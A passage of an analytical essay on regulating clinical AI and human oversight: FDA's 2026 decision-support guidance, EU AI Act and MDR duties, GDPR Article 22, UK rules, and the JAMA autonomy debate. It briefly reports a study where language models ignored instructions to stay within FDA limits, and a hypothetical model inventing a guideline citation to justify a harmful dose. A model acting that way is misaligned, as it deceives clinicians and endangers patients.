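In 2022 the FDA held that a program failed this criterion if it gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" instead of a list of options. It still holds that a specific output or directive fails. But where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now intends not to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software remains a device in law. Some commentators have missed this distinction, including the law firm Cooley, whose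 *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* describes software with a single recommendation as potentially non-device CDS. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides by the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), confirms that these products meet "all criteria except for Criterion 3". A developer may notice no difference unless the FDA withdraws its discretion, which Gonzalez and Newberger note it can do if it sees a need to.

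The FDA also loosened its approach to risk scores. In 2022 it treated any risk score or probability for a specific disease as a specific output, which made the software a device. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) explains that software counted as a device even if it only told a doctor that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease. The 2026 guidance omits this statement and lists several risk scores among the products that qualify for enforcement discretion. A program that shows a 70% probability of bacterial infection might now reach a hospital without the FDA's review if its use is not urgent.

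The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device, and the change is mostly in its legal reasoning. In 2022 the agency relied on the recommendation criterion, and critics objected that the statute did not mention time there. The FDA then moved the point to the review criterion, which fits the text better because a doctor who has no time to review the basis for a recommendation can hardly review it independently. The January 6 version of the guidance left in a stray reference, which Polsinelli's lawyers suspected was an oversight. The FDA deleted it on January 29 and reissued the guidance.

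The agency also asks for somewhat less explanation than before. It now accepts a summary of the software's general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, and advises developers to put the most important information first and avoid overloading the user. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the change for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, because the 2022 requirements had seemed nearly impossible to meet. It may also help doctors, who are more likely to read a short summary than a long one. But a shorter summary can leave out details that would reveal a fault.

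Neither version defines its key terms. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate", or when a decision is "time critical". The condition that only one option is appropriate also fits some of the agency's own examples poorly. Doctors often have more than one reasonable antibiotic to choose from, and a risk score is not a treatment option.

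### Three products and their near twins

The guidance pairs products that qualify for enforcement discretion with close variants that do not.

A program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The program meets the signals criterion because it receives the finished test result rather than the instrument's raw signal. Its inputs are ordinary facts about a patient, so it also meets the information criterion. It fails the recommendation criterion, as the FDA reads it, because a risk score is a specific output. If the doctor also has the time and information to review the score, the program qualifies for enforcement discretion.

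If the program instead used the same facts to predict a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, it would fail the review criterion because the doctor would have to act quickly, as Faruq and Deoras confirm. It would also no longer meet the other three criteria, so it could not qualify for enforcement discretion, and the FDA would regulate it.

The FDA does not specify how far ahead a program must predict to be safe from regulation, an omission that Gonzalez and Newberger also noticed. In another example, a program that estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant qualifies for discretion, which leaves developers unsure about predictions between a day and three months ahead. A program that uses daily readings to predict when a patient with heart failure will need hospital care is a device because the FDA considers the decision time-critical, but the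 agency does not say how far ahead that program predicts.

For antibiotics, the eligible program recommends a specific drug based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. It fails the recommendation criterion because it gives only one recommendation, but it meets the other criteria, so the FDA does not regulate it. The variant also analyzes spectroscopy data, which record how a sample interacts with light, to diagnose a bacterial infection. These data count as a signal, so the program becomes a device, even if it explains its advice just as well and the doctor signs the same prescription.

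The feverish man's case is harder than either version because his doctor has to choose before the cultures come back. A program that warned her of possible sepsis would be a device, since the FDA lists sepsis alarms as urgent software. A program that only suggested a drug would match the eligible example, although the decision could be just as urgent. Sumant Ranji, a hospital physician at the University of California, San Francisco, observes in *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements* that the software the FDA leaves unregulated includes advice on antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which hospital patients can need urgently.

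The last pair of examples concerns radiology. A program takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary for the patient's report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The radiologist reviews, revises and finalizes the summary. This program qualifies for enforcement discretion because the radiologist has already looked at the image and the software works only with her words. A program that analyzes the image itself to produce findings or measurements fails the signals criterion, even if the radiologist revises and signs the report. A further variant does not analyze the image, but it fails the information criterion because it bases its diagnosis on unverifiable information.

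### A test of the software, not of the doctor

Under this scheme, a professional's ability to check the software can replace a regulator's check. The FDA can examine the evidence for a software device before doctors use it. If the software is exempt, its developer decides that it meets the four criteria, and each clinician has to judge it from the explanation supplied. This is sensible for a program that warns of a known interaction between two drugs, because a doctor can quickly check the drugs' labels. It makes less sense for a statistical model, because its faults may appear only when someone compares hundreds of predictions with what later happened to the patients, which a doctor who sees one patient at a time is badly placed to do.

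The legal test also does not depend on whether doctors carry out the check. The statute refers to what the software is "intended" to do, and the FDA judges this from the product's design, its labeling and, in some cases, tests of whether users can understand it. Developers do not have to show that doctors open the explanation, disagree with the software when it is wrong, or make better decisions because they reviewed it. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic whose staff accepted 99% of a chatbot's "low-risk" ratings over a year. That rate would worry a safety officer, but it would not by itself make exempt software a device under the law.

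It makes sense to test the software's design, because a company needs to know its product's legal status before the first sale, when nobody has used it yet. If the status depended on doctors' behavior, the same program could count as a medical device in a rushed hospital and be exempt in a careful one. But because the test looks only at design, an exemption is evidence at most that a doctor could review the software's output, not that the review protects patients.

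The reviewer doesn't have to be a doctor, either. The FDA defines a health care professional as anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide care, including nurses, pharmacists, dentists, physical therapists, psychologists, clinical social workers and technologists. A triage nurse who acts on a risk score before a physician has seen it breaks the World Medical Association's rule, read literally, but she can be the kind of user the FDA has in mind. The agency expects the explanation to suit that user, so a summary written for cardiologists might not be enough for software meant for nurses.

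Patients do not count as reviewers. Decision support software for patients or their caregivers is a device, although the FDA chooses under other policies not to enforce its rules against some of it. A woman who has managed her diabetes for thirty years may understand an insulin calculation better than a newly qualified nurse, but only the nurse's ability to check it can help exempt the software.

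### Critics who find the rules too strict

Scott Gottlieb, who led the FDA from 2017 to 2019, objected to the 2022 guidance in *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine* (2025). He reported that many makers of electronic record systems had left out analytical features to avoid costly and uncertain regulation. Those features could be the most useful, because software inside the record can combine a patient's test results, notes and history without the doctor having to copy anything into another program. Gottlieb feared that, under the FDA's reasoning, an AI tool could count as a device simply because it was so good that doctors would tend to accept its analysis in full. He proposed regulating decision support according to how it presents its analysis to clinicians, not how they use it, and then checking its effects in practice.

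This proposal is hard to reconcile with the statute, because Congress wrote "rely primarily" into the review criterion and the FDA therefore has to consider how clinicians are meant to use the software. Gottlieb also worried that one AI function could turn a whole record system into a device. The FDA addresses this with a separate policy for products with several functions, which lets it assess the device function without treating all the others as devices.

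The objection to the rule on single recommendations is stronger. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Invest in FDA's Use and Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the statute does not distinguish between one option and several, which left the 2022 guidance open to legal challenge. Senator Bill Cassidy also complained in 2024 that the guidance departed from the Cures Act, according to *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, a post by the insurer Medmarc. According to Covington, the FDA seems to have put significant weight on the plural "recommendations" in the statute. That is a thin basis for such an important distinction. The rule also does little against automation bias, because a ranked list meets the criterion, and a busy doctor can accept the first drug on a list as quickly as the only drug on the screen. Enforcement discretion solves the practical problem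 for developers but does not change the FDA's reading of the law.

The USC report added that strict rules might make care less safe. If developers hold back software made for clinical decisions, doctors may turn to general-purpose chatbots instead. In one survey it cites, most physicians said they already used such chatbots in clinical decision-making, for tasks like diagnosis and checking drug interactions. This is a real drawback of regulating only the specialist products, but it is also an argument for giving the chatbots more attention.

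Cooley's lawyers criticize the evidence behind the rule on urgent decisions. They note that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were common, and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The citation is weak for such an important rule, but the concern itself is better supported, since researchers have also studied automation bias in clinical settings, including in experiments on doctors. However, a sepsis alarm is valuable because it is fast, and a rule that delays its arrival in hospitals may also lead to deaths. The FDA holds that such software needs prior regulatory review because the doctor has too little time for her own. That division of work is reasonable if the agency's review is quick and thorough enough to justify the wait.

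### Critics who find them too loose

Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan, who study AI and patient safety at the University of Maryland, think the 2026 changes are too permissive. In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), they warn that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed the FDA's approval could now reach clinics without it. They also doubt that an explanation is enough to make a doctor's review effective. A program that summarizes a patient's history for the doctor can include too little or too much. If it leaves out a symptom, the doctor may never ask about it, and if it lists every possible diagnosis, she may order needless tests. Goodman and Morgan want trials that compare different ways of presenting this information to doctors, but the review criterion does not require such trials.

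Gonzalez and Newberger, whose readers include the companies that benefit, also ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They think some of its past oversight was too cautious, but they see a danger in risk scores and likely diagnoses that nobody has properly validated. The guidance recommends that developers describe their validation studies, but the FDA does not check the quality of those studies before an exempt product is sold.

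A deeper objection is that a large language model, which generates text by predicting likely words, may be unable to show a doctor the real basis for its advice. Xu gives three reasons. The model's calculations do not form a chain of reasoning that a doctor could inspect, and any explanation it writes afterwards is only more output. The sources it cites may be invented or may not support its claim. It may also give a single confident recommendation without showing how uncertain that recommendation is. Xu argues that such a product could comply with the wording of the guidance and still defeat its purpose.

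In Xu's invented example, a model advises a doctor on the dose of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.7, a sign of poor kidney function. The drug's label calls for half the usual dose if a patient meets at least two of three conditions: an age of at least 80, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a creatinine level of 1.5 or more. This patient meets all three. The model's output recommends the full dose, with a false statement that the patient does not qualify for the lower one and a citation to a guideline that does not exist. The hurried doctor approves the full dose, and the patient has a severe bleed.

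Xu's first reason is weaker than it seems, because doctors can check advice without knowing how it was produced. They cannot inspect a colleague's brain, but they can check the colleague's advice against a guideline. The FDA interprets the "basis" of a recommendation in much this way, as the evidence, the facts about the patient and the general method. A doctor who opened the apixaban label could have found the mistake without knowing anything about the model's calculations. The point about invented sources is harder to answer. The review criterion works only if the explanation helps the doctor find errors, and a fluent false explanation makes them harder to find. To avoid being misled, the doctor would have to look up every source, which would remove much of the reason for using the software.

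A chatbot also makes it harder to say what a product is intended to do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024), in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, instructed two popular language models to stay within the FDA's criteria for exempt software. The models readily gave advice that only a device may give. Newer models may follow such instructions better. But the same chatbot can summarize a guideline for one doctor and advise another on an emergency, so a classification based on a fixed function fits it badly.

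Defenders of the 2026 guidance can reply that the change is modest. Covington does not consider it a fundamental deregulatory shift, because software that analyzes images, supports urgent decisions or advises patients is still a device. The FDA told reporters that the changes would give developers more flexibility and predictability (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*). The agency can also withdraw its enforcement discretion if a product proves dangerous, but it would first have to learn of the danger, and it will have less information about products it never reviewed.

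Neither side has much guidance from the FDA on generative AI. Makary presented the January changes as a boost for AI, but the document mentions AI only in passing, as one method a developer might disclose. In August the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the FDA in its response, *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), not to apply the framework to software outside the statutory definition of a device. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

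The FDA's exemption covers only federal device law. States regulate the practice of medicine, and the USC Schaeffer Center notes that software the FDA doesn't regulate may still have to comply with state rules. Developers of a program that prescribes by itself therefore face both a federal and a state obstacle, and Utah's waivers for Doctronic remove only the state one.

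## What European and British law require of human oversight

In the European Union, software with a medical purpose is a medical device even if a doctor can check its reasoning, whereas the United States can exempt such software from device law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, adds a requirement for human oversight. Its oversight duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and they require much less than a doctor's approval of every output. EU data protection law comes closer to requiring that, and it already applies.

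### How a diagnostic program becomes high-risk

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017 sorts devices by risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The class depends on what a decision could do to the patient, so having a doctor check the software's output does not lower it. For example, a program that marks suspected pneumonia and collapsed lungs on chest X-rays probably belongs in Class IIb or III, even if a radiologist also looks at each image, because a collapsed lung can be fatal if nobody notices it.

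From Class IIa upwards, manufacturers need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities appoint to assess products. This requirement also brings the program under the AI Act. Article 6(1) of the Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, makes an AI system high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws listed in Annex I, which include the MDR, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. High-risk status does not change a device's class under the MDR, according to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), an explainer on the EU's guidance about the two laws.

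The guidance leaves a gap for software that hospitals make themselves. The MDR lets a hospital build devices for its own patients under certain conditions. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, these devices are not high-risk under Article 6(1) unless a notified body has assessed them. A hospital could therefore write its own X-ray program and use it without meeting the AI Act's oversight requirements, although it would have fewer resources for testing than a large manufacturer.

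An AI system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes triage of emergency patients. A program that decided how soon the feverish man should see a doctor could therefore be high-risk, whatever its class as a device.

### What Article 14 requires the provider to build

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the firm that places the system on the market. The provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. The article lists five things that the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

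The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The provider of the X-ray program would have to tell radiologists how often it misses a collapsed lung and which patients and X-ray machines it has not been tested on. The provider could also build in a warning for images unlike those used to test the program. Such a warning might have helped with the pneumonia algorithm that had learned features of its original hospital, but only if the developer had known what to warn about.

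The people overseeing the system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the EU AI Act mentions by name. Suppose a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, two of which show a collapsed lung, and the program finds 90% of these. It will miss one every five days on average. If ten radiologists share the work equally, each will meet a missed case only about once in fifty working days. A radiologist who has seen the program get it right for weeks has good reason to trust it, and a line about automation bias in the manual may do little to keep her alert. The provider could do more by asking her to record her own reading before she sees the program's, though Article 14 does not prescribe this or any other method.

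The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly. If the program displays "0.8" beside a lung, the radiologist needs to know whether this means that the lung has an 80% chance of being collapsed or only that the score is above the alarm threshold. Highlighting the suspicious part of the image might also help her, provided the highlighting reflects what drove the score.

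The people overseeing the system must be able to decide not to use it "in any particular situation", and to disregard, override or reverse its output. A reporting screen that would not let a radiologist sign her report until she accepted the program's finding would break this rule. If the program had moved a patient to the bottom of the reading list, she would need a way to move him back up.

Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that stops it in a safe state. For the X-ray program, that might mean every unread image returns to the radiologists' ordinary queue. Switching the program off would not be safe if images waiting for its analysis then disappeared from view.

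### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons" and does not mention physicians, so a radiographer or specialist nurse could do the review. The World Medical Association would accept only a licensed physician. Other laws may narrow the choice. Under EU radiation protection law, for example, clinical responsibility for each medical X-ray, including evaluation of the result, rests with a doctor, dentist or other health professional whom national law entitles to assume it.

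Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each output of a medical AI system. By contrast, its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. EU lawmakers could have required similar approval for medicine but did not. Instead, oversight of medical and other systems must match the risks, the context and the "level of autonomy", a phrase that would make little sense if the Act allowed no autonomy. The program that orders an antibiotic unless a doctor objects within fifteen minutes could therefore satisfy Article 14, if the provider could show that someone was really able to step in.

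Effective oversight in this sense is hard to verify. A notified body can confirm that a stop button works, but whether a radiologist will notice a wrong finding depends on her workload and training as well as on the software. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) uses effective oversight as its key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the uneven division of duties between the provider and the organisation that uses the system, and question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough. Their doubt is reasonable, because telling a radiologist that people trust machines too much may not change how much she trusts the system she uses.

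### What Article 26 requires the hospital to do

The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Crootof and colleagues think a human can fairly bear responsibility under nearly the same conditions, but they also include time. A court or regulator could treat time as part of "support", since a radiologist with ten seconds for each image has little support.

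For the X-ray program, the hospital would have to decide who oversees the findings, train those people and give them the authority to reject a finding. It would still be free to organise its own staff, so it could have a radiologist check every image, or a radiographer check the routine ones and refer the difficult ones. To the extent that it controls the images the program receives, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the program's purpose. If the provider designed the program for adults, the hospital should not send it X-rays of children.

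The hospital must also monitor the program and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the program may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. These reporting duties go further than the World Medical Association's statement, which makes reporting optional.

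Article 26 requires a hospital to tell patients that AI was used in a decision about them only if that use is listed in Annex III. The duty might therefore cover a patient triaged by software in the emergency department, but it does not cover a patient whose X-ray was read with the help of AI. Data protection or national law may still require the hospital to inform the second patient.

### The Digital Omnibus and the delay to 2028

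The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed most of these duties. The EU's Official Journal published it on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements for high-risk AI in medical devices and other Annex I products now apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. For the uses in Annex III, such as emergency triage, they apply from December 2, 2027. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing the technical standards and setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

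Even in August 2028, the duties will not cover every program in use. They will apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design later changes significantly. An X-ray program sold in July 2028 could therefore stay in a private clinic for years without meeting Article 14. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The clause leaves unclear whether public hospitals count as public authorities, so this deadline may not protect their patients.

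One duty already applies to hospitals that use AI. Since February 2025, they have had to attend to their staff's "AI literacy", meaning their knowledge of how to use AI. The omnibus weakened this duty, so hospitals must now take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The omnibus also addressed overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety laws. If the MDR already gives equal or better protection on some point, the European Commission can limit the matching requirement in the AI Act, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by August 2, 2027, and either the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block them. The requirements it can limit include Article 14 but not Article 26, so it could relax what the X-ray program's provider has to build,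 but the hospital would still have to assign competent people to oversee the program.

Removing Article 14 entirely would be hard to justify on this basis. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use and to provide instructions, which overlaps with Article 14's duty to help users understand and interpret the output. But the MDR has no equivalent of Article 14's rule on automation bias. Under the omnibus, a provider subject to both laws does not need two separate examinations, because the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of its device assessment.

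### A reform that could remove the oversight duties

A separate reform of the MDR could have a larger effect. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated December 16, would simplify the rules on medical devices and change the list of product laws in the AI Act's Annex I.

The proposal would revise Rule 11, and lawyers disagree about how much this would change. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects some software to move into a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest because almost all medical software would still be in Class IIa or above. A program that fell to Class I would usually no longer need an outside assessment, so it would no longer be high-risk under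 Article 6(1). Articles 14 and 26, which require human oversight, would then not apply to it unless Annex III covered its use.

The Commission also proposed moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, so neither article would have applied directly to the X-ray program. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission would have had to take the Act's requirements into account when it wrote further rules under the MDR. In May 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed in the omnibus to keep medical devices in Section A, and Gleiss Lutz concluded that the broad exemption would not happen.

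The reform is still going through the legislature. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes committee amendments that largely keep the Commission's proposal, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in November that the Parliament would vote in December. The member states adopted their negotiating position on December 8. That day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, warned in its statement *Medizinprodukte* that the position would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Some of its members earn fees from those checks, so it has an interest in keeping them, but its warning suggests that the safeguards for AI devices are not fully settled.

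### When a person's involvement does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. A program's decision to send someone home from hospital or start antibiotics would probably meet that test. The EU's Court of Justice treats the right as a prohibition, so the patient does not have to object first.

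An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A decision based on health data also requires either explicit consent or a law that permits the use of the data for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, the organisation needs suitable safeguards for the patient's rights.

Hospitals usually process health data without asking for consent, because the GDPR has a separate ground for diagnosis and care. That ground is not enough for a solely automated decision, and neither is the ground for protecting the life of someone who cannot consent. If the program orders the feverish man's antibiotic while the only doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest, the hospital needs his explicit consent or a law that specifically allows the automated decision. A confused patient with a high fever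 may be unable to give valid consent, even though he is the kind of patient who could benefit most from an automatic order.

Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from European data protection authorities, a hospital cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a doctor click "approve" on every order. The authorities require meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. A person who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence over it does not meet this standard. An order that a doctor approved without opening the patient's record might therefore be solely automated in law.

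A program can meet the FDA's review criterion if its design lets a doctor check its advice, and it can meet Article 14 if its design lets someone step in. Article 22 depends on what people do in practice, so the same program could be lawful on a ward where doctors really consider its orders and unlawful on one where they do not. A high rate of agreement with the program would not show whether doctors had considered its orders, so an inspector would need to know how long they spent on each order and what they looked at.

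In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company that calculated people's likelihood of repaying a loan and passed the scores to banks, which made the final decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a company that produces risk scores for patients could be making automated decisions if doctors nearly always follow the scores.

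The analogy has limits. The court was worried that people would otherwise have no effective protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A doctor has other evidence about her patient and can examine him, so she depends less on the score than a bank that knows little else about an applicant. The risk of depending on it is greater when she has only the score and other patients are waiting.

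Article 22 does not guarantee safe care. A doctor may consider an order carefully and still get it wrong, and a program acting autonomously with the patient's consent may do better than the doctor would. Other laws, including the EU's Product Liability Directive, govern compensation for harm.

### The United Kingdom's separate path

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, which has no equivalent law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI mainly under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from EU directives of the 1990s. The EU replaced those directives with the MDR, which Great Britain did not adopt. As a result, some software that needs a notified body in the EU is Class I in Great Britain, where its manufacturer can usually declare its own compliance. British hospitals can also buy devices that carry the EU's CE mark, so the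 X-ray program might still have an EU certificate.

These device rules require a manufacturer to show that a product is safe and performs as intended, which may include evidence about how clinicians will use it. None of them requires a doctor to approve an AI output. Since June 2025, stricter rules on monitoring after sale have required manufacturers to collect information about how their devices perform in use, which could reveal faults that no individual doctor would notice.

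As part of a wider reform of device law, the British government decided in 2022 to move more software into higher risk classes, in line with international guidance. The MHRA also runs AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators work out how to test new AI devices. In September 2025 it set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, under Alastair Denniston of the University of Birmingham, to advise on a new framework, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission called for evidence on how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individuals, whereas the device rules deal mostly with manufacturers.

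EU device law still applies in Northern Ireland, so the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers the proposed reform of the MDR. The reform could change the rules for a hospital in Belfast without changing them for one in Birmingham.

The United Kingdom has also rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The new rules, in force since February 2026, allow organisations to automate significant decisions more freely, provided they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

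Decisions based on health data remain under tighter limits. A hospital can still automate such a decision only with the patient's explicit consent, or if there is a reason of substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The reform therefore helps lenders automate loans much more than it helps hospitals automate prescriptions.

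## The arguments for and against keeping a doctor in charge of every decision

Most rules that put a doctor in charge of medical AI assume that the doctor's review makes care safer, or at least no worse. In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published a challenge to that assumption by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the University of Pennsylvania; the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla; and his son Neal, who runs a virtual clinic company. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* predicts that in medicine's cognitive work, AI alone will probably give better care than a doctor alone or a doctor with AI.

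### Five tasks and a forecast

The cognitive work consists of five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. For the feverish man in the emergency department, these tasks cover nearly everything from the first question to the prescription except drawing his blood and listening to his chest. Emanuel and his co-authors reviewed research published since January 2024 and concluded that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at all five.

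Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes some of the studies behind this conclusion. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians rated how well Google's system AMIE drew out patients' complaints as favorable 97% of the time, compared with 50% for human doctors. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

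A program could beat doctors on average and still make mistakes that a doctor would catch, so these results alone do not count against human review. The *JAMA* paper therefore also argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having a doctor check its work makes the results worse. It bases this on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and on research into algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies have found this aversion, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

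They also compare medicine with chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone had surpassed even the best teams of a human and a computer. The comparison shows that such a partnership can stop being useful, but a chess program has complete information about the position, and the result of a game is clear. In medicine, a doctor may know something about a patient that is missing from the record, and two good doctors may disagree about what a good result would be.

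The authors forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". But they think radiology still works best with a doctor and AI together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, and they accept that current robots cannot perform surgery or deliver babies by themselves. Even when autonomous systems are ready, they may not be in use. Emanuel told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that nobody has yet settled who should approve such systems, who pays when they make mistakes, or how to charge for their work.

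### How far the studies support the claim

Most of the evidence comes from simulations, as the authors acknowledge. The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the argument "remains unproven" because the studies were not done in real-world medicine. Some of the comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the Microsoft study, for instance, they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, a restriction no hospital would impose.

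Emanuel replies that a lack of rules on approval, liability and payment is holding back tests on real patients. This explains the gap in the evidence but does not fill it. According to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, he also says that the forecast looks four years ahead and asks whether anyone doubts that AI will be far more advanced than doctors by then. This reply is better because most of the studies predate models that reason through a problem before answering, and both GPT-4 and o3 have had several successors, so the published results probably understate what AI can do now.

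The authors treat old models unevenly, however. They set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they cite an experiment in which GPT-4, itself an old model, reasoned better alone than doctors did with its help, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) points out. This is partly defensible, because a newer model would probably also beat doctors if an old one did, whereas an old model's failure is little evidence that newer ones would fail. But how well doctors perform with AI also depends on their own behavior, and doctors who have used these systems every day for two years may handle the advice differently from those who first used them in an experiment.

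Two of the authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, whose models supply some of the evidence. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He is probably right that this is common, but that is a reason to read those essays more carefully too. Doctors without such interests also face the question. In *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, Kolata quotes one who has not worked with AI companies and who says that he and many colleagues now have to ask when to "get out of the way".

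### Wachter's case for doctors with AI

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, was one of the article's targets. In his book *A Giant Leap*, he predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the highest tier of care, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". He concedes that, given a curated set of facts, AI will often diagnose and plan treatment better than people, and that doctors who intervene may get in the way. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026) also accepts that AI will eventually learn to accurately summarize the problem in a messy real case. That post includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler.

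The first disagreement is over whether patients can give an AI the facts it needs. Wachter points out that patients usually don't know which details matter, and cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much worse when laypeople described a case to it than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that the laypeople were describing somebody else's illness. One might read that a patient had the worst headache of their life and tell the AI only that it was a bad headache, which someone in that much pain would not do. This is a fair criticism of the study, but an AI can still miss important facts in real cases. Relatives often speak for patients who are too confused to do so, and a man who knows exactly how bad his headache is may not think to mention his stiff neck.

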